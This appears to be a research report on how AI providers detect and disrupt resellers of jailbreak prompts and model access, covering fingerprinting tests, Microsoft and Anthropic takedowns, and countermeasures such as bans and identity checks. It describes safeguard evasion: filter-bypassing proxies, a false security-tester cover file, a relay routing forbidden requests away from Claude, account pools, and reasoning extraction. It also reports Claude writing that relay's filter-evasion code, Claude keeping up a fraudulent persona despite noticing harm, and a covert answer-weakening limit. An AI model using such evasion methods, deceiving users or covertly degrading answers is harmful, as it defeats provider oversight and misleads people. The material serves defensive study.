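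Google Threat Intelligence Group says Google disabled all the accounts and AI Studio projects it had linked to Xanthorox. AI Studio is Google's platform for developers building with Gemini. Google did not explain how it found the accounts or whether the recovered prompt helped. It also did not name the other commercial products, whose providers may have had linked accounts to disable too.

Trend Micro's review suggests that the seller of Xanthorox worried about detection. The seller threatened to close the accounts of customers who made phishing sites. Xanthorox also could not browse the web, and Sancho and colleagues think the seller left out web access because Google might have noticed the requests.

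### Testing whether a service uses a known prompt

Suppose an investigator has recovered a jailbreak prompt from one service and suspects that a second service uses it too. If the second chatbot won't reveal its instructions, the investigator can compare the two services' answers. Researchers call this prompt membership inference. Levin and colleagues proposed a method called Prompt Detective in 2025 to help companies find out whether someone had copied their system prompts. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe how it works:

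1. The investigator runs the known prompt on the model that the suspect service is thought to use, and puts the same questions to both, several times each.
2. A program converts every answer into an embedding, averages the embeddings from each side, and computes the cosine similarity of the two averages.
3. For each question, the program mixes the answers from both sides, splits them at random into two equal groups, and computes the similarity again. It repeats this many times.
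4. The program counts how often the random groups were at least as different as the real ones. This share is the p-value.

If both sides use the same prompt, the real groups should look like any random split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce groups that differ as much as the real ones, the program classifies the prompts as different.

Kröger and Barkett used the method to detect whether someone had added a religious or political bias to a system prompt. They tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, with five questions in each experiment. Their results total 650 comparisons. The test missed 10 of the 454 cases where the prompts differed (2.2%) and wrongly reported a difference in five of the 196 where they were the same (2.6%). Most of the prompts were only a few sentences long, but 50 comparisons used a real Grok prompt.

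The method is better at ruling out a match than at proving one. A high p-value means only that the test found too little evidence of a difference, possibly because the investigator asked too few questions or the wrong ones. A low p-value doesn't prove that the prompts differ, because the suspect service might use the same prompt with a different model.

An investigator with several candidate prompts can instead ask which one makes the answers most likely. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so it can also compute the probability of a finished answer. For an answer x and candidate prompts A and B, the comparison is

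Λ = log P(x | A) − log P(x | B)

A positive value favours A. One answer is usually weak evidence, so the investigator adds up the values from many.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested whether a hidden prompt can be detected from a model's answers. Amram told a small open model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should behave helpfully, then removed any answers that gave this away. He scored the rest with the model's base version, which had not been trained as an assistant. Given 30 answers produced under the secret prompt and 30 produced without it, this method ranked the two sets correctly about 94% of the time. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance when asked directly which prompt had produced the answers.

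Companies rarely release the base versions of their commercial models. Amram found that a base model from another family sometimes worked instead, but the test is strongest with the real prompts and the model that wrote the answers. A provider has that model, so it could run this version of the test on answers that a customer or journalist sends it. This would be most useful when the provider has not kept the original request.

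### Identifying the model from its answers

Before a provider searches its traffic for a recovered prompt, it helps to know whether the service uses the provider's model. A chatbot's claim about which model it runs on is weak evidence, because the seller can instruct it to give any name. Researchers have developed better tests, mainly to catch resellers that charge for an expensive model and supply a cheaper one.

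*Real Money, Fake Models* used a method called LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. The researchers tested 24 models offered by three resellers. Eleven failed, and another three gave answers unusually far from the official model's. Two of the resellers offered a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

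The researchers built six services of their own, three honest and three that swapped the model, to estimate how often their tests were wrong. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. A second test, Model Equality Testing (MET), checks whether two sets of answers could come from the same model. It wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest cases and missed 18.67% of substitutions.

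Error rates may be much higher when a reseller uses the right model but adds its own system prompt or changes other settings. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, compared five tests under six such configurations, which included roles such as customer support and medical triage. Each test had 30 chances to raise a false alarm and 60 chances to catch a substitution:

| Test | What it compares | False alarms | Substitutions caught |
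|---|---|---|---|
| MET | The overall distribution of answers | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| ZeroPrint | How answers change when the question changes slightly | 23 of 30 | 45 of 60 |
| LLMmap | Answers to fixed questions | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| IRIS | Biases in supposedly random answers | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| KBF | Answers to obscure factual questions | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

MET caught every substitution only because it flagged nearly everything. *AgentProv* (2026) found that adding a single space changed MET's verdict on three of five models. The same paper checked 75 services on OpenRouter and found that 44% departed from the model's official template for formatting conversations, and that some added hidden system prompts.

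Some of the failures reported in *Real Money, Fake Models* could therefore have come from added prompts or changed settings instead of a different model. Passing an identity test doesn't guarantee normal service either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the LLMmap test, yet these same versions did badly on medical questions. The researchers suspect that the resellers used the real model but reduced how much it reasoned before answering.

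Fang and colleagues' KBF test is less sensitive to added prompts because it uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. For example, if asked when a minor bridge opened, one model might always answer 1911, even if that is wrong, while another might always answer 1923. A help-desk system prompt is unlikely to change either answer.

The auditor first collects questions that the official model answers consistently. It asks them again to measure how often the model disagrees with its own earlier answers, and calculates a cautious upper limit for this rate, p₀. Then it puts the questions to the reseller. If k of the reseller's n answers disagree with the official ones, the test calculates

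P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀

This is the chance of seeing at least that many disagreements if the reseller's error rate were no higher than p₀. If that chance is below 5%, the test flags the reseller.

In the main experiment, KBF detected all 155 substitutions that could have saved a reseller money or trouble, with no false alarms in 16 tests of honest services. It also flagged seven of 28 models on six reselling platforms, and six of the seven were sold as Claude. On one platform, answers from "Claude Opus 4.6" differed from the official answers 47.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% when the official model was tested against itself. One audit of this model cost $0.24, excluding question preparation.

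Resellers can also swap the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. When one answer in ten came from a substitute model, an audit of 200 requests caught the reseller at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute model and request settings tested. False alarms on 26 honest services never exceeded 6.9%. But the auditor needs a copy of the advertised model, so an outsider can't use this test on Claude, Gemini or most of OpenAI's models.

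Mei and colleagues also tested a service that openly adds its own system prompt, and their method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A hidden prompt, rather than a cheaper model, may therefore be what triggers a flag. That would be a useful clue to someone looking for jailbreaks, but it wouldn't reveal what the prompt contained.

A reseller might also try to fool the tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes that other researchers have trained a weaker model to pass as a stronger one.

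### Searching the provider's traffic

If the evidence points to a provider's own model, investigators can send that provider the recovered prompt. Recovered prompts often contain small errors, so the provider should search for shared word sequences instead of an exact match.

An investigator could also send the service a harmless question containing an unusual phrase, then tell the provider the phrase and the time, although none of these studies describes doing so. If the reseller forwarded the question unchanged and the provider kept the text, the provider could search for the phrase to find the request and the account behind it. It could then read the full system prompt and look for other accounts that use the same prompt. This would work even if the chatbot had refused to reveal its instructions.

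A match is stronger evidence of who is selling a prompt if the prompt isn't yet public. Lin and colleagues published all 182 distinct jailbreak prompts they found, which gave providers prompts to search for but also let anyone copy them. EscapeGPT's prompt already resembled one on a public jailbreak site, so a match alone might not have identified its seller.

A provider that has not kept old requests can still check new ones as they arrive, as long as the seller keeps using a similar version of the prompt.

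## What published takedowns show

Six published cases, one from Microsoft and five from Anthropic, resemble the resale of a jailbreak prompt. In some, a business passed many people's requests to a model through accounts it controlled. In others, an operator repeatedly sent the model the same instructions. None is known to combine one account, one jailbreak prompt and thousands of customers. The companies explain what first drew their attention in only three cases, and it wasn't a repeated prompt in any of them.

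### Storm-2139 and the stolen Azure keys

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a network that resold access to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited content. It then found that thieves had taken the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft told the court that it did not know how the thieves had obtained all of the keys. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, members of the network collected exposed credentials from public sources.

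Customers used a program called de3u, which had a simple page for describing the image they wanted. De3u sent the description to a second program, a reverse proxy, which used a stolen key to forward it to OpenAI's image model DALL-E. The proxy saved a copy of the resulting picture on an Amazon server in Virginia and returned the picture to the customer. It could also remove the hidden label that Azure adds to each picture, which would make a picture found online harder to trace to Microsoft's service.

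By default, Azure rewrites image prompts to make them safer before the model receives them. Microsoft alleges that de3u was designed to prevent this rewriting and alerted customers when a filter had rejected their prompt, which helped the group learn how to get around the filters. Microsoft describes the two programs without mentioning any fixed text sent with every request. This is weak evidence that no such text existed, because Microsoft left the prompts out of its court filings to avoid spreading them.

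Microsoft doesn't explain how it discovered the stolen keys in July 2024. Its complaint describes Azure's abuse monitoring but doesn't attribute the discovery to it. A customer could also have reported an unusual bill. Azure normally keeps prompts and generated content for up to 30 days, so investigators could probably review about a month of traffic.

Microsoft says the group generated thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent, but does not say how many customers the group had. The only figure comes from an email to Microsoft's lawyers that described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published the email as an example of the messages its lawyers received after the lawsuit became public. Several of those messages came from suspected members who were blaming one another, so a rival could have exaggerated the number.

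The amended complaint describes seven of the end users. Four made prohibited images. The other three got into the service but did not appear to make anything that broke Microsoft's rules. Seven people are too few to represent the whole customer base, but these three suggest that some customers just want cheap or free access. A provider that looked only at these three users' requests would have found theft but no sign of a jailbreak.

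Microsoft sued on December 19, 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). A federal judge in Virginia allowed it to seize a website the group relied on, and the court made the filings public in January 2025. In February, Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia in Iran, Alan Krysiak in Britain, Ricky Yuen in Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn in Vietnam. It dropped its claims against a fifth person, in Illinois, to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, but kept the right to sue again. It also said it was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

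Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025) lists legal claims including computer fraud, racketeering and a breach of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Most of the case rests on the stolen keys, but in the copyright claim Microsoft argues that the group bypassed the company's content filters to reach protected software. If a court accepted that argument, a provider might be able to use it against a jailbreak reseller who had opened and paid for a genuine account.

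Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a 2026 summary of its cases, reports no ruling on these allegations against the group, which it calls FizzDogg. Microsoft says it seized the domains used to sell access and dismantled the system, but it mentions no arrests and doesn't say whether the group tried to return. The summary reports prison sentences in one other case and arrests in another, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned similar results here. Microsoft's *The Digital Crimes Unit* lists its enforcement posts up to October 2026, and none after February 2025 has a title about the group.

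Microsoft's action may also have left part of the business running. Microsoft alleges that one defendant maintained a version of the proxy for Google's cloud, and that two others ran versions that worked with several companies' models. Microsoft can cancel only its own keys, so a proxy that still held other companies' keys could have kept serving customers from a new address.

### Two romance-scam businesses

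Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot that helped romance scammers write to their targets. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and offered models from several companies. It advertised Claude as its "high EQ model", meaning the one good at emotional replies, and used other models to improve profile pictures. It could write for different stages of a scam, and in several languages for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. Its own messages were mostly in Chinese.

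Anthropic learned of the bot from an independent researcher, which suggests that its own monitoring had not yet identified the service, although it may already have flagged some of the accounts. The bot's purpose might not have been clear from the requests alone. In one example, a user asks the bot to compliment a potential victim, which an honest dating assistant would also do.

The figure of 10,000 users probably covers the whole bot, so the number who chose Claude is unknown. Anthropic does not say whether the bot sent Claude a fixed prompt, or how many accounts and requests the bot used. It also doesn't mention a ban, but it may have left that out, since it says in the same report that it banned the accounts behind several other schemes.

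Anthropic's September 2026 report compares this bot with a much larger business, GTG-15001, the China-based studio that used Claude to run fake personas on its own dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. They sent about 170,000 messages a day, or an average of up to 94 per person over the two weeks.

The studio advertised its service as fully human, but about one profile in four belonged to a real person, whom the studio paid per message and per video call. These workers could appear on live video when a user became suspicious. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for them to tap, and an image model produced profile pictures. Users paid for more messages with coins they bought in the app.

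The system prompt instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to lead the conversation through fixed stages. An honest game might also instruct a character to stay in role, which helps explain why Anthropic found that the prompt read like ordinary role-play. The business was fraudulent because the studio promised users that they would meet real people.

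Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some where a user disclosed a serious illness or was in acute distress, the harm came up in its reasoning, but it still replied in character. A provider that searched the model's reasoning as well as its answers might therefore have found a few warnings, even though the service produced almost no refusals.

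Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the operation, including many throwaway accounts and some held by the studio's employees. It also gave information to other AI companies and told Apple and Google how the apps had avoided their store reviews. It doesn't say what led it to the studio, how long the apps had been running before the two weeks it measured, or whether the studio returned.

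### Two relays used by scientists

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that would affect its ability to spread and to evade the immune system. The classifier blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because the application also said the work would take place at a military research institute.

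The request led to a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in places where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform routed their requests through servers in the United States and used a service with zero data retention, which hid what they were asking. Its developers also used Claude to build the platform, but through resellers and false accounts that did not have zero data retention. This is probably how Anthropic learned so much about the platform, even though it could not go back and read most of the platform's traffic.

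The platform in this case sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and Anthropic describes no jailbreak prompt. After the first bans, the developers added a test that failed if a forbidden biology request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. This is a problem for a provider that judges accounts by counting violations, because the platform's traffic to Claude would look more harmless as the platform got better at helping its customers get forbidden answers.

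Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered under new identities, while its customers continued to reach Claude through the zero-retention service. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude provided editorial help on its results. Anthropic says it is still banning accounts as it detects them.

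The second relay ran on a single account that someone had opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. In a few days, more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through the account. If 15 customers exchanged 20,000 messages, each would average more than 1,300. Few people type that much in a few days, so some of the customers were probably using coding agents or other automated software.

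One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application proposed to find genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the body's defences. The biology classifier didn't block the work, because the application focused on weakening a virus. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to disable those defences.

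The case shows that a provider can work out that one account is serving several unrelated people, though Anthropic does not explain how it told them apart. It traced the account's logins to proxies that a group of banned accounts had also used, but that is evidence about the reseller, not the customers. Anthropic does not mention a shared prompt, and the customers seem to have wanted access to Claude more than freedom from its rules. Anthropic says it banned the accounts in its biology cases, but does not say whether this reseller opened another one.

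### Fixed prompts that nobody resold

Alibaba's campaign to extract Claude's reasoning is the clearest published example of a fixed prompt repeated on a huge scale. Anthropic normally withholds Claude's full reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training their models on it. Alibaba's operators saved the reasoning their added prompt produced and used it to help train several versions of the company's Qwen models.

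Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, an average of about 1.6 million a day if the campaign ran throughout those three months. Even at the campaign's peak, each account averaged fewer than 860 exchanges a day, which a busy legitimate product could match. The repeated prompt would have been much better evidence than the volume of any one account, but Anthropic does not say that the prompt exposed the campaign. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group.

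In one sense, this prompt was a jailbreak, because it was meant to obtain something Anthropic had deliberately withheld. But a reviewer looking for malware or weapons would probably have passed it, because the underlying tasks were mostly ordinary programming and engineering. To recognise a jailbreak prompt, a provider needs to know what kind of forbidden result to look for.

Another AI company, which Anthropic doesn't name, tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the company then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. A jailbreak seller could develop a product the same way. Exact matching would miss the testing stage because every request is different, but a classifier should easily detect thousands of attempts to get the same forbidden result.

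Anthropic's 2025 report contains a much smaller example. An extortionist who may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month kept a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. The file claimed that the user was an authorised security tester with support contracts, and the program supplied this cover story in every session. The file worked much like a persistent jailbreak prompt, but the extortionist was its only known user. Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this type of attack.

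Over ten days, Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly sent almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. The requests contained no reported jailbreak. Moonshot spread them across 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. At that rate, each account would look like a hobbyist's, so the provider could recognise the service only by connecting the accounts.

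### How close the cases come to a resold jailbreak

The Telegram bot came closest to a resold jailbreak prompt in its number of customers, the second biology relay in its use of one account, and Alibaba in its use of one prompt. GTG-15001 combined a shared prompt with many people, but the prompt looked ordinary and the people had not come for forbidden answers. They were the service's victims, so a provider that treated them as suspects would have made a serious mistake.

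Xanthorox and the role-play service that Permiso recorded in 2024 are better matches, because both sent jailbreak prompts to commercial models. But we don't know how many customers either had, and the detailed record of the role-play service came from researchers, not the AI provider.

In September 2026, Microsoft and the healthcare security group Health-ISAC used a US lawsuit to shut down EvilTokens, a criminal AI platform sold through Telegram. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* that customers paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month for tools that helped them break into accounts, study stolen inboxes and plan fraud. British police arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, who Microsoft alleged were operators, and later released them on bail.

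*Microsoft takes down ‘EvilTokens’ hacker service that used AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that EvilTokens had reached thousands of organisations in six months and that Microsoft's action against it included seizing 50 websites. CircleID's *Microsoft Disrupts EvilTokens AI Cybercrime Service Linked to 12,000 Compromised Inboxes* puts the number of affected inboxes at more than 12,000. None of these figures counts paying customers. Deciding whether EvilTokens was a resold jailbreak would require knowing which model it used and what instructions it sent, but the coverage focuses on the break-ins.

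Far more criminal services use AI than resell access to a model. Of the four operations since 2023 that Microsoft's 2026 summary labels as AI abuse, only Storm-2139 resold model access. The other three sold phishing kits, cheap virtual computers and fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Counting every "AI crime service" in the news would therefore greatly overstate how often providers have found the pattern.

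### What the companies leave out

Microsoft and Anthropic choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September 2026 report covers the most notable and novel cases it found, which "aren't typical misuse". A small reseller with an ordinary jailbreak would be unlikely to appear in such a report, even if such resellers were common. Microsoft says it wants its lawsuit to deter others and set a precedent, which favours cases with identifiable defendants and obvious victims. The lack of an exact match among published cases is therefore weak evidence that reselling a jailbreak system prompt to many users is rare.

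Large services that run on one account may also be rare because a single ban would stop the whole business. This gives a reseller with thousands of customers a strong incentive to spread them over many accounts. On this explanation, a large service on one account would be unusually careless or would last only a few days. The published cases fit this explanation too, since the operations with the most traffic used hundreds or thousands of accounts.

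The companies disclose little about how they found these services, and what they do disclose varies widely. Elsewhere in its 2025 report, Anthropic says it found one malware developer through Clio and another attacker through ad hoc investigation. It found a large group of North Korean accounts by starting from public reports and information shared by other organisations. In a separate North Korean case, its automated systems banned two of four new accounts before they sent any prompts, and the operator abandoned the rest. A reseller banned before sending any prompts would leave no jailbreak in the provider's records.

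Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of a detector would help sellers avoid it. But it also prevents outsiders from judging the evidence. Anthropic does not publish the full prompt from the dating apps, so readers cannot check its claim that the prompt looked ordinary. Microsoft also omits the image prompts. The published counts also come without an explanation of how the companies decided that an image was harmful or that an account belonged to a particular operator.

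None of the six case descriptions includes the number of innocent accounts the provider suspected or banned. Anthropic's review of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions gives some idea of how much harmless activity such a search can turn up. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The researchers may still have broken Anthropic's rules about where people can use Claude, so these were not necessarily false positives. But they show that a suspicious affiliation is a poor guide to what someone is doing.

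Connections between accounts can be just as ambiguous. In the same report, Anthropic describes a group of Russian freelancers who used Claude to develop software for attack drones. It linked nine accounts to the group, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. If Anthropic linked any of those eight by mistake, that account's own requests would have given it little evidence of the error.

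Missed cases are harder to count because the provider doesn't know about them. Anthropic does publish some failures. In one set of surveillance cases, it reports that Claude refused a request but complied when the user tried again, and that in another operation Claude complied over many sessions without intervention. These examples show that its safeguards sometimes fail, but not how often.

Independent researchers could help a provider estimate what share of jailbreak services it catches. If they bought access to 20 services that used the provider's model, and the provider had already flagged 12 of them, that would suggest it was catching about 60%. The estimate would be rough, because researchers mostly find services that advertise openly, and the provider may find those more easily too. None of the six case descriptions includes such a comparison.

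In the table, "not stated" means that the company's description of the case does not give the information.

| Case | Who supplied what | People and requests | Fixed prompt | What led to detection | Provider's response | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | A network resold Azure image generation through stolen keys | Thousands of harmful images; number of customers not stated | None described; Microsoft withheld the prompts | Prohibited content made with customers' keys | Lawsuit, seized domains, four named defendants | Not stated |
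| Telegram romance bot | A bot offered scammers Claude and other models | More than 10,000 monthly users; requests not stated | Not stated | A lead from an independent researcher | Not stated | Not stated |
| GTG-15001 | A studio ran Claude personas on its own dating apps | At least 25,000 people; about 2.36 million messages in two weeks | Yes, an ordinary-looking role-play prompt | Not stated | Bans; information shared with AI companies, Apple and Google | Not stated |
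| Life-sciences platform | A platform gave researchers access from unsupported countries | Dozens of researchers; requests not stated | None described | A blocked request about a virus | Bans, action against relays, information shared with AI companies and governments | Within days |
| Single-account relay | A reseller shared one Claude account | More than a dozen customers; tens of thousands of messages in days | None described | Not stated | Ban | Not stated |
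| Alibaba | Operators collected Claude's reasoning to train Alibaba's models | More than 151 million exchanges in about three months | Yes, to extract reasoning | Not stated | Bans | Moved to other accounts |

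## What the provider can do and how resellers respond

Bans did not end every operation in these cases. Alibaba moved its traffic to other accounts, and the life-sciences platform returned within days. A provider can also respond more narrowly, by refusing a single request, or more broadly, by warning competitors or going to court. The table lists the options from narrowest to broadest. Providers have published few timings, so most entries are inferred from how each measure works.

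| Response | Evidence it needs | How fast it works | Who else it hurts | What the reseller learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | A high classifier score for one exchange | Before or during the answer | Honest users whose requests look harmful | One request failed |
| Block one end user | Repeated violations under one end-user identifier | At once | Anyone who shares the identifier | Which customer drew attention |
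| Block the prompt | Confirmation that the text is a jailbreak | Minutes or hours, on every account | Honest accounts that copied the text | The provider knows the prompt |
| Retrain the model or a classifier | At least one working example | Days or weeks | Honest users with similar requests | The jailbreak has stopped working |
| Slow or cap the account | Suspicious volume or repeated violations | At once | The account's honest users | Little, if the limit looks routine |
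| Require identity verification | Signs of resale or of a forbidden location | At once, if access stops until the check is complete | People without suitable documents | The provider suspects the account |
| Ban the account | Confirmed violations | At once | Every customer of the account, and the owner of a stolen key | The provider found this account |
| Ban linked accounts | Signs of a common operator | At once, after an investigation | Unrelated accounts that share a feature | Which accounts the provider could connect |
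| Warn other providers | A pattern that others can search for | Depends on the others | A business wrongly named, at several providers | Nothing until the others act |
| Sue | Evidence that will stand up in court | Months | People wrongly named in public filings | A great deal, if the filings are public |

### Refusing requests and blocking the prompt

A single refusal reveals little, but a reseller who sees thousands can tell which requests fail and when a new version of the prompt works better. Anthropic briefly tried a less visible method than refusal, for a different purpose. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers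 accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and within a day it had apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. According to Fortune (2026), flagged requests would openly go to an older model, and the API would return a reason.

Secretly giving flagged customers worse answers would probably slow a jailbreak reseller down, since its own customers would first have to notice the change. But honest customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers too, and wouldn't know that they had anything to appeal.

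The provider can refuse every request that contains the jailbreak prompt. Blocking one end user does little, because the next customer's request contains the same text. Refusing the prompt interrupts the reseller's service on all its accounts at once, without affecting other traffic on those accounts. Because the accounts all fail together, the reseller can easily guess that the prompt is the problem. The refusals could also block a security company that is testing its own product against a jailbreak it found online.

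### Retraining against the jailbreak

Retraining takes longer, but it targets the technique behind a prompt as well as its wording, so it should also stop many rewritten versions. In June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to its report *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

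Those 18 days are only a rough guide to how long a repair takes. Anthropic had a strong reason to hurry because its best public model was offline, but it spent part of the time reviewing the evidence with the government.

Attackers can work faster than this. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting. The institute also found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Its testers are experts, so most resellers are probably slower. However, resellers can borrow published techniques, and many sell content that providers guard less heavily than help with cyberattacks.

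A provider can't retrain against every jailbreak at once, so it has to decide which ones are urgent. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a severity scale to help with this. Anthropic's proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can obtain it. A resold prompt would score high for ease of use, because the customer only has to type a request. Its availability is harder to score, because anyone who pays can use the prompt even though almost nobody has seen its text.

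### Limits and identity checks

Providers usually describe milder steps before a permanent ban. Google's *Abuse monitoring* says the company may email a Gemini API customer to ask about suspicious use, limit the customer's access, or suspend it temporarily. As a last resort, Google may permanently close the customer's access, including to other Google services. Google keeps prompts and answers for 55 days to look for violations, so its staff can review that traffic before deciding which step to take.

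OpenAI may temporarily withdraw its cybersecurity models from a whole organisation that doesn't send end-user identifiers, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from customers with zero data retention, presumably because it can't read them later.

A cap on requests per account works poorly against a reseller with many accounts. If 1,000 customers each send 20 requests a day and the provider limits every suspicious account to 100, the reseller needs 200 accounts to serve them all. The cap makes the service more expensive to run and may also leave more accounts for the provider to find.

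Identity checks raise the price of each account further. Anthropic says it can require a check when its systems detect signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail. Individuals need a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Someone verifying a company must also give its legal name, address and registration number. People can try again after a blurred photo or a technical fault. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company also asks some users for government ID and makes no exceptions.

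Identity checks would hurt a business like Poison Claude, which relied on accounts with free credit. Finding a different person to show a passport for each account could easily cost more than the account earned. A reseller with a few large accounts could afford the checks more easily. Passing a check proves only that a real person is behind the account, not what that person will send or whether someone else will be using the account a week later.

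Okta recommends that AI companies require a passkey, a login credential tied to a device, when people sign up. It has not seen passkeys used in any of the sign-up fraud it tracks. However, Okta sells login systems that use passkeys, and fraudsters may not have needed passkeys because other services let them register without one.

### Bans and pools of accounts

A provider may be able to ban a reseller on evidence of unauthorised resale alone, without proving that the prompt is a jailbreak. OpenAI, for instance, lists sharing accounts or API keys in violation of its terms among the activities that can lead to account closure. Automatic bans can also affect the wrong people. VentureBeat reports that this happened to some Anthropic users when the company tightened its checks on outside tools that imitate Claude Code.

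Resellers usually respond to bans by spreading their traffic over many accounts and replacing those that are closed. In February 2026, Anthropic described proxy networks that distribute requests across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, so that no single ban stops them. One network, with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, mixed attempts to copy Claude's abilities with requests from unrelated customers. If a network of 20,000 accounts spreads its traffic evenly, banning 1,000 of them removes only 5% of its capacity.

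Some of the software for running a pool of accounts is free. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a hacking group linked to China had tried to use a public script that automatically registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. Another group used programs that combine Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single connection. Google doesn't say that either group sold jailbreaks, but a reseller can download the same programs, as can an honest company that wants to manage several models in one place.

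Keeping spare accounts speeds up recovery, as it did when Alibaba switched to a second group of accounts. The first group used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home internet connections.

Operators can also move to a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic says the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, which they judged less well protected. A provider that saw only the drop in Fable traffic might have concluded that the safeguards had ended the copying attempts altogether.

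### Linking the accounts

To close a pool, the provider has to work out which accounts belong to it. A shared jailbreak prompt is useful evidence, but unrelated people may have copied it from the same website, so providers also look for other connections between accounts.

Anthropic found that the accounts DeepSeek used had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It concluded that the operators were spreading requests across accounts so that none became overloaded. An honest company with several accounts might do the same. Moonshot used a mixture of account types and access routes, which made its hundreds of accounts harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic traced them by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but most jailbreak sellers would have no such profiles.

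Network addresses can expose a careless operator. At one AI video company, Okta counted more than 105,000 sign-up attempts, probably by bots, from 251 addresses, an average of about 420 per address. But many honest people can share one address through an office network or virtual private network, and a residential proxy may give a fraudster the same address as an innocent household. Google suggests that providers analyse network data associated with the programs that pool accounts. Those programs also have honest users, so a match can only be a starting point for an investigation.

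Payment details may not link a reseller's accounts, because an operator with virtual cards can use a different number for each one. Accounts registered within minutes of one another with similar disposable email addresses look suspicious even when the cards differ, but they could also belong to students on a training course who are avoiding marketing emails.

Even a correct link between accounts may show only that they share a supplier. Some accounts in Alibaba's second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese companies. If a jailbreak seller rented access from such a supplier, the seller's prompt would appear in accounts that also served people who had never heard of the seller.

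A simple calculation shows why one link is seldom enough. Suppose 100 of 100,000 new accounts belong to a jailbreak reseller. A certain registration pattern appears in 90% of the reseller's accounts and in 1% of the others:

- The pattern flags 90 of the reseller's accounts and 999 others, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to the reseller.
- If the provider also requires a second, independent sign with the same rates, it flags 81 of the reseller's accounts and about 10 others. About 89% now belong to the reseller.

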